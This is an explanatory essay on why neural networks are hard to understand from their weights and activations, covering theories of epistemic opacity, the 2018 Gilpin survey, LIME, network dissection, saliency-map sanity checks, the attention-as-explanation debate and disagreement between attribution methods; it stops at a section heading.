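# Why neural networks are hard to understand from their weights and activations

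## What does it mean to call a neural network opaque?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large set of numbers that no programmer chose. An automatic procedure called training adjusts those numbers until the program does well on examples. Chatbots, image classifiers and speech recognisers all work this way. Researchers call such networks opaque because they can read every number in a network and still not be able to explain how it produces its outputs. The word covers several complaints, some of which no longer apply once a company publishes its network.

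### Weights, activations and neurons

A network takes numbers in and gives numbers out. An image enters as the brightness of its pixels, and text enters as a list of numbers for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Between input and output lie layers, and each layer consists of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number that reaches it by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero:

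a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A neuron with two inputs might have weights of 2 and −3 and a bias of 1. Inputs of 4 and 1 give 8 − 3 + 1 = 6, so the neuron outputs 6. Inputs of 1 and 2 give 2 − 6 + 1 = −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron's output is called its *activation*, and the network computes it afresh for each input. The weights and biases, together called parameters, stay the same whatever the input.

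The bend in the ReLU lets layers build up very complicated functions. Without it, two layers in a row would multiply the input by one matrix and then by another, which is the same as multiplying by a single third matrix, so a hundred layers could do no more than one. But the bend also makes the effect of any given weight depend on which neurons the input has switched on.

Training starts from random weights and a *loss function*, which scores the network's errors. A language model predicts the next token, and its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next: about 1.39 for a probability of one quarter, about 0.11 for nine tenths. Calculus then yields the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. *Gradient descent* moves each weight a small step in the direction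 that lowers the loss,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this on fresh batches of examples a great many times. Nobody chooses the individual steps or writes down a reason for them. When training stops, the weights stay fixed and people run the network on new inputs, which is called *inference*.

### The transformer

Most large language models use a design called the transformer, which turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through alternating attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes each layer as computing something from the current vector and adding the result back in. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The paper calls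 this sum the *residual stream*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head calculates how much the current token should draw on every earlier one, then adds in a mixture of their information, weighted accordingly. In "the Eiffel Tower is in", a head might carry something about "Eiffel" forward to the final "in", where the model has to predict a city. The MLP layers process each position separately. They contain neurons of the kind described above, though current models often use a smoother curve than the ReLU. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) treats this architecture formally and concludes that the residual stream is the only channel between components at different layers and positions. After the last layer, one more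 matrix turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

According to NVIDIA, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which it uses 95 billion for any one token, because it routes each token through only a few of its many alternative MLP blocks. Its weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can read all of them.

### Access and understanding

People usually call an opaque system a "black box". Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes. The phrase conflates two largely unrelated claims.

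Calling a neural network opaque can be a claim about access. A person who types questions into a chatbot sees only text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "black box" in this sense for studies that examine only pairs of inputs and outputs. Studying the internals requires access to the activations and a way to alter them, and they point out that deployed products often provide neither.

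The other is a claim about understanding: people who hold every weight, and can record every activation, still cannot explain what the network does. A pocket calculator is closed to its owner, but its engineers understand it completely, whereas Qwen3.8-Max is open to inspection, but its engineers do not understand it completely. Barez and colleagues contrast artificial networks with brains because researchers can readily observe a network's internal states and intervene on them. Researchers who hold the weights can record every unit at once, replay the same computation exactly, and change a single value to see what happens. Neuroscientists would like to do the same with a brain. A shortage of measurements is therefore not what stops researchers from understanding a network.

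### Which kind of opacity survives publication?

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of machine learning to three sources. Companies and states keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical training to read code, and mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions does not match the scale and style of human reasoning.

*Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Nvidia published the weights, training data and recipes, and reinforcement learning environments for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. Little about the model is secret, and Nvidia's engineers have the technical training to study it. Yet neither they nor anyone else can explain how it reaches an arbitrary output. Secrecy and technical illiteracy therefore can't fully account for its opacity, which leaves the mismatch. The mismatch also occurs in small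 networks, such as Burrell's example of one that recognises handwritten digits. Its hidden layer did not split the task into pieces a person would choose, such as finding a horizontal bar or a closed oval.

Philosopher of science Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations helps explain what someone who has all the numbers may still lack. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defined opacity relative to an agent and a time. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given moment if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, such as the steps that matter to the justification of a mathematical theorem. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given human limits or those of whatever kind of being the person is. Humphreys thought that most computational science is essentially opaque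 to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. He was concerned with what people can do in practice, so he gave little weight to the idea that someone could "in principle" work through a simulation by hand.

Whether Qwen3.8-Max is essentially opaque depends on what counts as a relevant element, and Humphreys let that vary with the kind of process. If the elements are individual multiplications, the network is essentially opaque, because someone who has the weights can check any one multiplication but never all of them. By that standard, a weather simulation is also essentially opaque, even though meteorologists wrote and understand its equations. The definition then doesn't capture whatever is peculiar to neural networks.

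The elements could instead be larger facts about what whole groups of multiplications accomplish. Humphreys quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and you would still need some way to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. A physicist at least knows beforehand to look for turbulence and temperature, while someone reading a network's activations mostly doesn't know what to look for. This second reading of "elements" seems to fit better. It makes opacity the lack of a good description, and because the definition refers to a time, the lack may shrink as researchers find better descriptions. Whether it could ever disappear is an empirical question.

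The word "all" makes the definition awkward, because a network that researchers have half explained counts as opaque, just like one that nobody has studied. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, defends the view that opacity comes in degrees, and Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Treating opacity as a matter of degree suits neural networks, which researchers tend to explain piece by piece. Most accounts attribute opacity to the limitations of the people who study a system, but Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from those limitations. The dispute matters in practice because better tools and skills should reduce opacity that comes from investigators' limitations, but researchers may have to build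 networks differently to reduce any that comes from the networks themselves.

### What a transparent network would be

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described three things that transparency, the opposite of opacity, might mean: *simulatability* for the whole model, *decomposability* for its parts, and *algorithmic transparency* for the training procedure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three terms.

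A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Qwen3.8-Max is far from simulatable. It needs at least one multiplication for each of the 95 billion parameters it uses on a token, so a person doing one a second without sleeping would need about 3,000 years per token. Lipton attributed this sort of failure to a model's size rather than its type. A large enough linear model or a deep enough decision tree fails too, and a compact neural network can be more transparent than either. But size doesn't determine whether people understand a model. *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Owen Shen's overview in The Gradient, gives the example of nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new item by looking up the most similar stored ones. This method is easy to follow even with billions of stored items. Conversely,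 a student could do the arithmetic of a ten-neuron network by hand and still not know why it produced its answer.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a medical decision tree, one node might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Shen trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits and printed some of its weights. They were meaningless as a list, but the weights for "0" formed a rough ring with an empty centre when laid out in the same grid as the pixels. This works because each weight belongs to one pixel, and people know what a pixel is. In a deep network, nearly every weight connects one hidden unit to another, so even a reader with access to all the weights can't interpret them this way without knowing what those units respond to.

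Using readable parts can also make a model less accurate. Shen built a small decision tree from features with plain meanings, such as the width of the digit and its number of corners, and it classified 33% of the training images correctly. A tree of the same depth that used raw pixels got 50% right. Even readable weights can mislead. Lipton notes that a linear model may show a positive or negative link between vaccination and flu risk, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

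Public weights do least to meet the standard of algorithmic transparency. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge on a unique solution, even for unseen data. Lipton wrote that deep learning has no comparable guarantee, and that its optimisation methods clearly work but researchers do not understand how. Another laboratory with Nemotron's recipe and enough hardware could repeat the training, but it could not prove beforehand what the result would be. The term has since changed meaning, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses it for models whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. Any network with public weights meets this later definition but not Lipton's.

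Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency. People explain their decisions after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. I don't think the comparison is very reassuring, even if it means critics hold networks to a standard no person meets. Lipton gives the example of admissions officers who cite "leadership" or "originality" for choices actually based on race or gender. He warns that developers who tune a system's explanations to please people may get the same kind of plausible falsehoods from it.

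### Training and the finished network

Simulatability and decomposability concern the steps by which the finished network turns an input into an output, while algorithmic transparency concerns why training on particular data produced these weights and not others. Explaining one does not explain the other. If someone worked out completely how a network adds two numbers, they still would not know why training produced that method when, as Shen points out, many other settings of the weights would generally perform about as well. Similarly, a complete log of every batch and step of training would show how each weight got its value but not what the weights do together.

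Barez and colleagues treat the study of learning over time as a research programme separate from the analysis of a fixed model. They also mention that the two overlap for some models, which keep changing after release through contact with users or their surroundings. A test result then describes an earlier version of the network than the one that is running.

### The comparison with ordinary software

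Ordinary programs can be enormous too, and people manage to maintain them. The difference lies in how they come about. As Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, explained it, a software team starts with a goal or a design document, writes source code, and compiles the code into a binary, the string of instructions that the machine executes. A network's developers start with a training objective and go straight to parameters. Nothing like source code ever exists in between. In an earlier note, Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, had matched up the remaining parts:

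| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Weights |
| Processor that runs it | Architecture |
| Contents of memory during a run | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron, or a direction in the space of activations |

Programmers record their intentions in source code by writing comments, dividing the code into functions and giving variables names like "interest_rate" that show what a number is for. Developers also write code for a neural network, but it covers the architecture, the loss and the handling of data. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The code contains no rule for translating French or declining a request.

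Ordinary software can be opaque too. Programs have bugs, and Humphreys's simulations were opaque even though people had written them. But when a program misbehaves, an engineer can compare what the code does with what its author was trying to do. An engineer can't make that comparison for an individual weight in a network, because training set the weight only to lower the loss.

An engineer who has a binary without its source code is in a more similar position, and Olah finds this somewhat encouraging because reverse engineers often do work out what large binaries do. They divide the computer's memory into variables and work out what each one represents. Olah expects networks to be at least as hard to understand as a large, complicated program. He argues that they require the same step, because a weight describes how one activation affects another and can't be interpreted until someone knows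 what both activations represent. Activations may be harder to divide into variables than memory is, since a layer can apparently store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

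## What did Gilpin and colleagues say in their 2018 overview?

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed methods for explaining neural networks in *Explaining Explanations* and proposed a standard for telling good descriptions from bad ones. Researchers need such a standard if opacity is the lack of a good description. The group argued that an explanation should be both understandable and accurate, and that it is hard to achieve both at once. Later experiments cast doubt on several of the methods in the survey, but this difficulty remains.

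### Why interpretability is not enough

The survey opens by citing an analysis of COMPAS, a widely used tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which found its predictions unreliable and racially biased. It also cites researchers who made image classifiers give any label they liked by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Gilpin and colleagues thought that people would want reasons before they trusted such systems, and that a description can be easy to follow without giving the real reasons. They therefore reserved the word *explainable* for models whose explanations are both interpretable and complete enough to answer questions and withstand an audit. They borrowed a rough test from philosophy, that an explanation has gone far enough when the person asking can no longer keep asking why.

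They define *interpretability* as how well people can understand a description of a system's internals. The description has to be simple enough for its audience and use words they understand, so it may be interpretable to an engineer but not to a patient. *Completeness* is how accurately the description describes the way the system works. An explanation is more complete if it lets people predict the system's behaviour in more situations. "It looks for wings" is an interpretable account of a bird classifier, but you can't use it to predict what the classifier will do with a photograph of an aeroplane.

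Anyone who has a neural network can explain it completely by listing all its parameters and operations, but nobody can use the list. Gilpin and colleagues gave the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier with about 5 × 10⁷ parameters, which performs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one image. No person could step through them all, and the same is true of Qwen3.8-Max. At the other extreme, the simplest descriptions often fail to predict what a network does.

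Their definition leaves unclear whether completeness means accuracy or what someone can actually predict. The two differ in the paper's own main example, where a computer can run the full list and get the output for any image, but a person can predict almost nothing from it. The definition works better if completeness means what a description would let someone predict if they could work through it.

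Gilpin and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge a method along the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness, rather than at a single level of detail. Suppose two methods each summarise a network as a decision tree. The first might match the network more often when the trees have three levels, and the second when they have twenty. Comparing only the three-level trees would favour the first method, even though the second is better when someone needs more detail. Gilpin and colleagues also wanted systems to offer users the more detailed versions, even if those are harder to read.

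This trade-off concerns descriptions of one fixed network, so it differs from the familiar claim that more accurate models are harder to understand. It also depends on which concepts are available, as Weinberg's glass of water suggests. A new concept could make a short description much more complete, and Gilpin and colleagues did not show how much of a network's behaviour we could describe with concepts as good as temperature and turbulence.

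### Three kinds of explanation

The survey sorts methods by what they explain and suggests different tests for each kind.

| What the method offers | Question it addresses | Examples | Suggested tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of processing | Why does this input lead to this output? | Simplified stand-in models, salience maps | Agreement with the original model; accuracy on a substitute task |
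| An explanation of representation | What information does the network contain? | Labels for layers, neurons or directions | Accuracy on a substitute task; detection of known biases |
| A network built to explain itself | Depends on the design | Attention, generated sentences | Human judgement; detection of known biases |

A substitute task measures something other than the network's decision, such as whether a neuron can locate lamps in photographs. Researchers also build a network with a known bias and check whether the explanation method exposes it.

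#### Processing: LIME

The survey's main example of a stand-in model is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain single predictions by any classifier. LIME first divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It makes many altered copies with some of the pieces missing, runs the classifier on each copy and records the outputs. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies more heavily if they resemble the original. The weights show which pieces pushed the prediction up or down. Formally, LIME chooses the explanation

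ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ],

where f is the classifier, g is a candidate stand-in, πₓ measures closeness to the input x, L is the stand-in's error near x, and Ω is its complexity. For text, Ω simply forbids more than a set number of words. The two terms correspond closely to completeness and interpretability, and this is why Gilpin and colleagues found stand-in models attractive. Anyone can measure how much accuracy a simpler explanation gives up.

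Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects.

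Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features it should find. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Gilpin and colleagues recommend measuring this kind of agreement between an explanation and the original model, but success on small decision trees and linear models doesn't guarantee success on a deep network.

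In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted it before they saw LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

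#### Representation: network dissection

ResNet's ten billion operations pass through only about 100 layers, each computing 64 to 2,048 channels per position in the image. Researchers can therefore try to label these parts instead of following each operation. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for the convolutional units of image classifiers. Each of these units applies the same weights at every position, producing a map of activations across the image.

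They assembled images in which people had labelled the pixels with over a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the 0.5% of positions where its activation was highest. They then scored the unit on every concept by dividing the area where the marked and labelled regions overlap by the total area the two cover. If they marked 1,000 pixels for a unit, and people had labelled 800 pixels as lamp, with 200 pixels in both sets, the score would be 200/1,600, or 0.125. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04.

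That threshold is low, because a unit can pass even if 95% of the combined area doesn't overlap. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people whether the labels fitted. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written labels. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because the list of concepts had few good words for simple visual patterns. The method can't identify a concept that is missing from its list.

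Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of that last layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though a network that undoes the rotation at the next step gives exactly the same outputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function while one has units that are much easier to label.

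A correct label for a unit doesn't show whether the network uses that unit in its decisions. Gilpin and colleagues suggest testing for known biases, which helps with this problem. They describe a test of Concept Activation Vectors, directions in activation space that correspond to concepts a researcher has chosen. The researchers trained versions of a network on images whose captions named the class with varying reliability. They used separate tests to find which versions depended on the captions, and could then check whether the caption direction was active only in those versions.

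#### Networks built to explain themselves

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that names the species of a bird and adds a sentence beginning with "because". They used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with five human descriptions per photograph. A classifier picks the species, and a second network writes the sentence from the image features and that species. Training rewarded sentences that resembled the human descriptions and sentences from which another classifier could identify the species without the photograph. For a western grebe, a suitable sentence mentions the red eye that distinguishes it from an albatross.

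Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system on 91 images. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, compared with 3.11 for one that described the image without knowing the species. But its sentences did not report how the classifier reached its answer. Hendricks and colleagues themselves distinguished *introspection*, which describes the mechanism, from *justification*, which describes how the evidence fits the answer. They chose justification because it would be more useful to people who do not know how computer vision works.

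They also gave the sentence writer the wrong species label, "painted bunting" (a colourful bird), for pictures of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole. The sentences then included colours that were not in the pictures. So the label can shape the stated reasons even when the image contradicts them.

Gilpin and colleagues recognised that this makes human judgement a weak test. When an explanation sounds strange, the fault may lie in the classifier or in the system that writes the explanations. A classifier may also decide for absurd reasons even when the explanation sounds sensible. The reasoning that language models write before answering raises a similar problem.

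### Explanations that persuade

People tend to prefer simple explanations, so researchers who rely on human ratings may reward simplicity rather than faithfulness to the model. Gilpin and colleagues took this warning from Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), which distinguished *descriptive* from *persuasive* explanations. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some faithfulness to suit its users' preferences, knowledge or expectations.

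Users more readily understand and trust models that match their beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, Herman argued, users will at some point rate an explanation that resembles their beliefs above one that resembles the model. Publication can make this worse, because researchers imitate the methods that score best. Herman proposed making the explanation faithful first and simplifying it in a separate step. A researcher might fit a decision tree with 40 levels as faithfully as possible, then cut it to ten for the reader. Others could then see how much less accurate the smaller tree was.

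Gilpin and colleagues called it "fundamentally unethical" to build trust with a simplified description whose limitations users can't understand, and worse to optimise the description to hide undesirable features of the system. Their own account of explainability is in some tension with this, because it lists gaining users' trust among the things an explanation may do. Herman counted trust as a persuasive goal. An explanation should raise or lower trust according to the evidence, as LIME's explanations did in the wolf experiment.

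### Salience maps after 2018

A salience map marks the parts of an input that mattered most to an output. Researchers can make one by covering each part of an image in turn and recording how much the output changes. A faster way is to calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in that pixel. Gilpin and colleagues noted that researchers often judged these maps by eye, and recommended checking them against the slower covering experiment.

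Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that judging saliency maps by eye can fail badly. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output end. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when that learning disappears. The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, did change. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers they randomised.

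In another test they trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training set but did no better than chance on new images, yet maps from Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues also found such maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", regardless of how the network reached it.

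Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank baseline and the actual image, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two. After randomisation, its maps still looked like the bird because the image is part of the calculation. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched those in the original map.

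These tests have limits too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. On pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced maps visibly different from those of a random network. Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new image classifier and took the large changes after randomisation as support for its maps. A map that passes does depend on the weights, but it can still highlight the wrong things, and for most real images nobody knows what the correct map would be.

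### Attention as explanation

Gilpin and colleagues placed attention among the designs that make networks easier to explain, because its weights show which information passes through. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether heavily weighted words are responsible for the output. They mainly studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence, with an attention layer on top.

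If attention weights show which words are important, they should agree with other measures of importance. For a recurrent network on film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. It was about 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately, probably because a recurrent network's state at each word includes information from the surrounding words, so attention to that position isn't attention to that word alone.

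Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction nearly unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights stressed "waste" and an alternative set stressed "was", but both gave a score of 0.01. A reader who saw only the second set would draw a very different conclusion about why the network judged the review negative.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each review, without finding a trained network that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks that gave similar predictions with different attention, though the differences were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler model that saw words without context. On film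 reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the ordinary weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, where 1 is perfect, so the ordinary weights evidently contained information about which words mattered.

They also found that attention was barely needed for some tasks. Forcing equal weights on all words reduced the score on one news dataset only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset was a poor test of whether attention explains anything. They thought attention offers *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. That seems right but incomplete. Attention weights accurately record how much one step draws on each position, but later steps determine what the network does with the information.

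*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides relied mainly on experiments. It also cites work that found attention in transformers follows sentence syntax, which suggests that attention can still help explain a model's general behaviour.

### When methods contradict each other

A practitioner who doubts one explanation method can try another, but the second may give a different answer. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

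Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on data about defendants, borrowers, news articles and images. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and a similar method called KernelSHAP agreed well when both used the same large patches, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Agreement therefore depends heavily on how finely a method divides the input.

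They also asked practitioners and researchers to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two methods can disagree about which features matter most without either being wrong. Suppose a loan score gives 1 point to applicants who have both a job and savings, and 0.7 points to homeowners. An applicant with all three scores 1.7. Removing either the job or the savings lowers the score by 1, while removing the home lowers it by 0.7, so the home seems least important. Shapley values, which methods such as KernelSHAP estimate, average what each feature adds over every order in which the features could be added. They give the job and the savings 0.5 each and the home 0.7, which ranks the home first. The formula is fully known and both calculations are correct. The rankings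 differ because removing either the job or the savings loses the whole point they earn together, while Shapley values split that point between them.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to such interactions and to correlations between features, and tries to reduce it by dividing the data into regions where neither matters much. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) attribute many conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as removing a feature. They argue that every method of this type makes assumptions, and want researchers to report them with the result. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes how even a single method's output shifts when its settings change.

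Explanations also depend on the choice of model. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could receive very different explanations, especially when one was a set of decision trees and the other was linear. The models may reach the same predictions in different ways, so the difference needn't be an error. But an auditor can't assume that an explanation of one model also applies to another that makes the same predictions.

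### Do simplified models explain at all?

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, questioned whether stand-in models such as LIME's should be called explanations. They compared these stand-ins to scientific models. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering but fails at very small scales, and its users know roughly where it fails. Someone who receives a LIME explanation usually doesn't know where it stops working.

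They borrowed an example about insects to show how a weighted sum fails. Suppose you think an animal is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If you then hear that it has three wings, you will probably assume it lost one, but if you hear that it has two, you may decide it is a fly. To believe it is a spider, you would need to hear both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings. No single weight for "number of wings" can describe these judgements, because the effect of a change depends on its size and on the number of legs.

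LIME also needs a baseline. Deleting a word is straightforward, but a pixel can't be absent, so the method has to replace it with something. Grey areas will seem to have no effect if the replacement is grey, and only fine texture will seem to matter if it is a blurred version of the image. A loan model that accepts only valid salaries has the same problem, since someone has to choose which other salary to compare against.

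Gilpin and colleagues described a trade-off between an explanation's simplicity and its accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues add a third factor, the range of inputs over which the explanation holds. The 2018 overview is inconsistent about this range. It defines completeness by the number of situations an explanation covers, but it recommends judging LIME, which approximates the network with a simpler model, by its accuracy near a single input. The simpler model can be nearly perfect near that input and still be useless for predicting what the network does elsewhere.

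For people affected by a decision, Mittelstadt and colleagues preferred *contrastive* explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome. An example is "you would have received the loan if your income had been £3,000 higher". One method searches for an input c that is close to the original x and gives the desired output T, by minimising

λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x),

where d measures the distance between the two inputs and λ sets how strictly the output must match T. The result is exact for that pair of inputs and needs no stand-in. But it describes only one alternative, which may not be the one the applicant cares about, and whoever chooses the alternative can steer the applicant away from a more awkward question. Mittelstadt and colleagues still saw a use for simplified models among experts who know their limits.

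### What the taxonomy leaves out

Gilpin and colleagues compared explaining a network's processing to tracing a program's execution, and explaining its representations to describing the program's data structures. Their comparison has no equivalent to explaining the program's instructions. A salience map might show that a network relied on the wheels in a photograph of a car, and network dissection might find a unit that detects wheels, but neither shows how the weights combine that unit with others to produce "car". Researchers now use the term *circuit* for a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation, and the survey has no category for circuits.

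Some of the rule-extraction methods it mentions come close. They turn each neuron into an if-then rule, layer by layer, and then merge the rules into statements about the input. But the computation required by one such method grows exponentially, so it can't be used on deep networks. Another method, DeepRED, produces decision trees that match the original network closely but can become very large. Both run into the problem the survey began with, because an accurate description that follows every neuron is nearly as hard to read as the network.

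Gilpin and colleagues also assume that researchers mostly know which concepts to look for. Network dissection starts from a list of labels, and Concept Activation Vectors start from a chosen concept. With sparse autoencoders, a later method, researchers find directions first and then work out what they mean. The survey's example networks are also small by current standards. Qwen3.8-Max has about 48,000 times as many parameters as ResNet.

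Gilpin and colleagues barely discuss training. They mention it in a paragraph on pruning, where they report that large networks contain small subnetworks whose starting weights make them easy to train. The rest of the survey is about what a finished network does or contains, although Bau and colleagues had already examined copies of a network saved at different stages of training. Bau and colleagues found that detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 updates, and they saw no sign that these units had first detected textures. None of the survey's three categories covers findings like this one, about when and how a part of a network developed.

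In their conclusion, Gilpin and colleagues complained that researchers rarely combined different categories of method. They encouraged researchers to evaluate an explanation with several measures suited to its purpose, and did not claim to know which measure was best. Circuit researchers combine two of their categories, since they have to establish what the parts of a network represent and interpret the weights to learn how one part affects the next.

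## Why do the weights not show what a network computes?

A weight sets the strength of the connection between two units of a network, but the effect of that connection also depends on the input, even in a network with only two neurons. This is the main reason a full list of weights can't be read like a wiring diagram.

### A network with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two ReLU neurons and one output:

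h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

For the input (3, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so y is 2. Raising x₁ by 1 increases both h₁ and y by 1. For the input (1, 3), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, so y is again 2, but raising x₁ by 1 now decreases both h₂ and y by 1. The same change to x₁ has opposite effects on y, although the weights are identical.

The difference lies in which neuron is on. When x₁ is larger, h₂ stays at zero, so the weights into and out of it don't affect the output. When x₂ is larger, the same is true of h₁. Which weights affect the output therefore depends on the activations. Everywhere, y depends on x₁, but a calculation that ignores the activations can miss this. Suppose we multiply the weights along each path from x₁ to y and add the results. The path through h₁ gives 1 × 1 = 1 and the path through h₂ gives −1 × 1 = −1, for a total of zero, which would mean that x₁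 has no effect on y.

The same thing happens in language models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a ReLU neuron has no effect on later layers when the input doesn't activate it. Weights also have no effect if they read from directions in which the current activations are zero.

Once you know which neurons are on, a ReLU network is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. For example, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) becomes x₁ − x₂ when only the first neuron is on and x₂ − x₁ when only the second is. But n neurons, each on or off, allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Two neurons allow four, although this network never uses one of them because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. Ten neurons allow 1,024, and 1,024 neurons, a small layer by current standards, allow about 10³⁰⁸. Real networks don't use all of their patterns, but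 they use too many to list. Many current models use smooth activation functions that don't switch cleanly between on and off, but the effect of a weight still varies with the input.

A network may still have a short description. In this one, y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, or |x₁ − x₂|. That description is both interpretable and complete in Gilpin and colleagues' sense. No single weight contains it, so someone has to notice what the two neurons do together to find it. This is quick with two neurons, but there is no known general method for doing it with millions.

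### Different weights, same function

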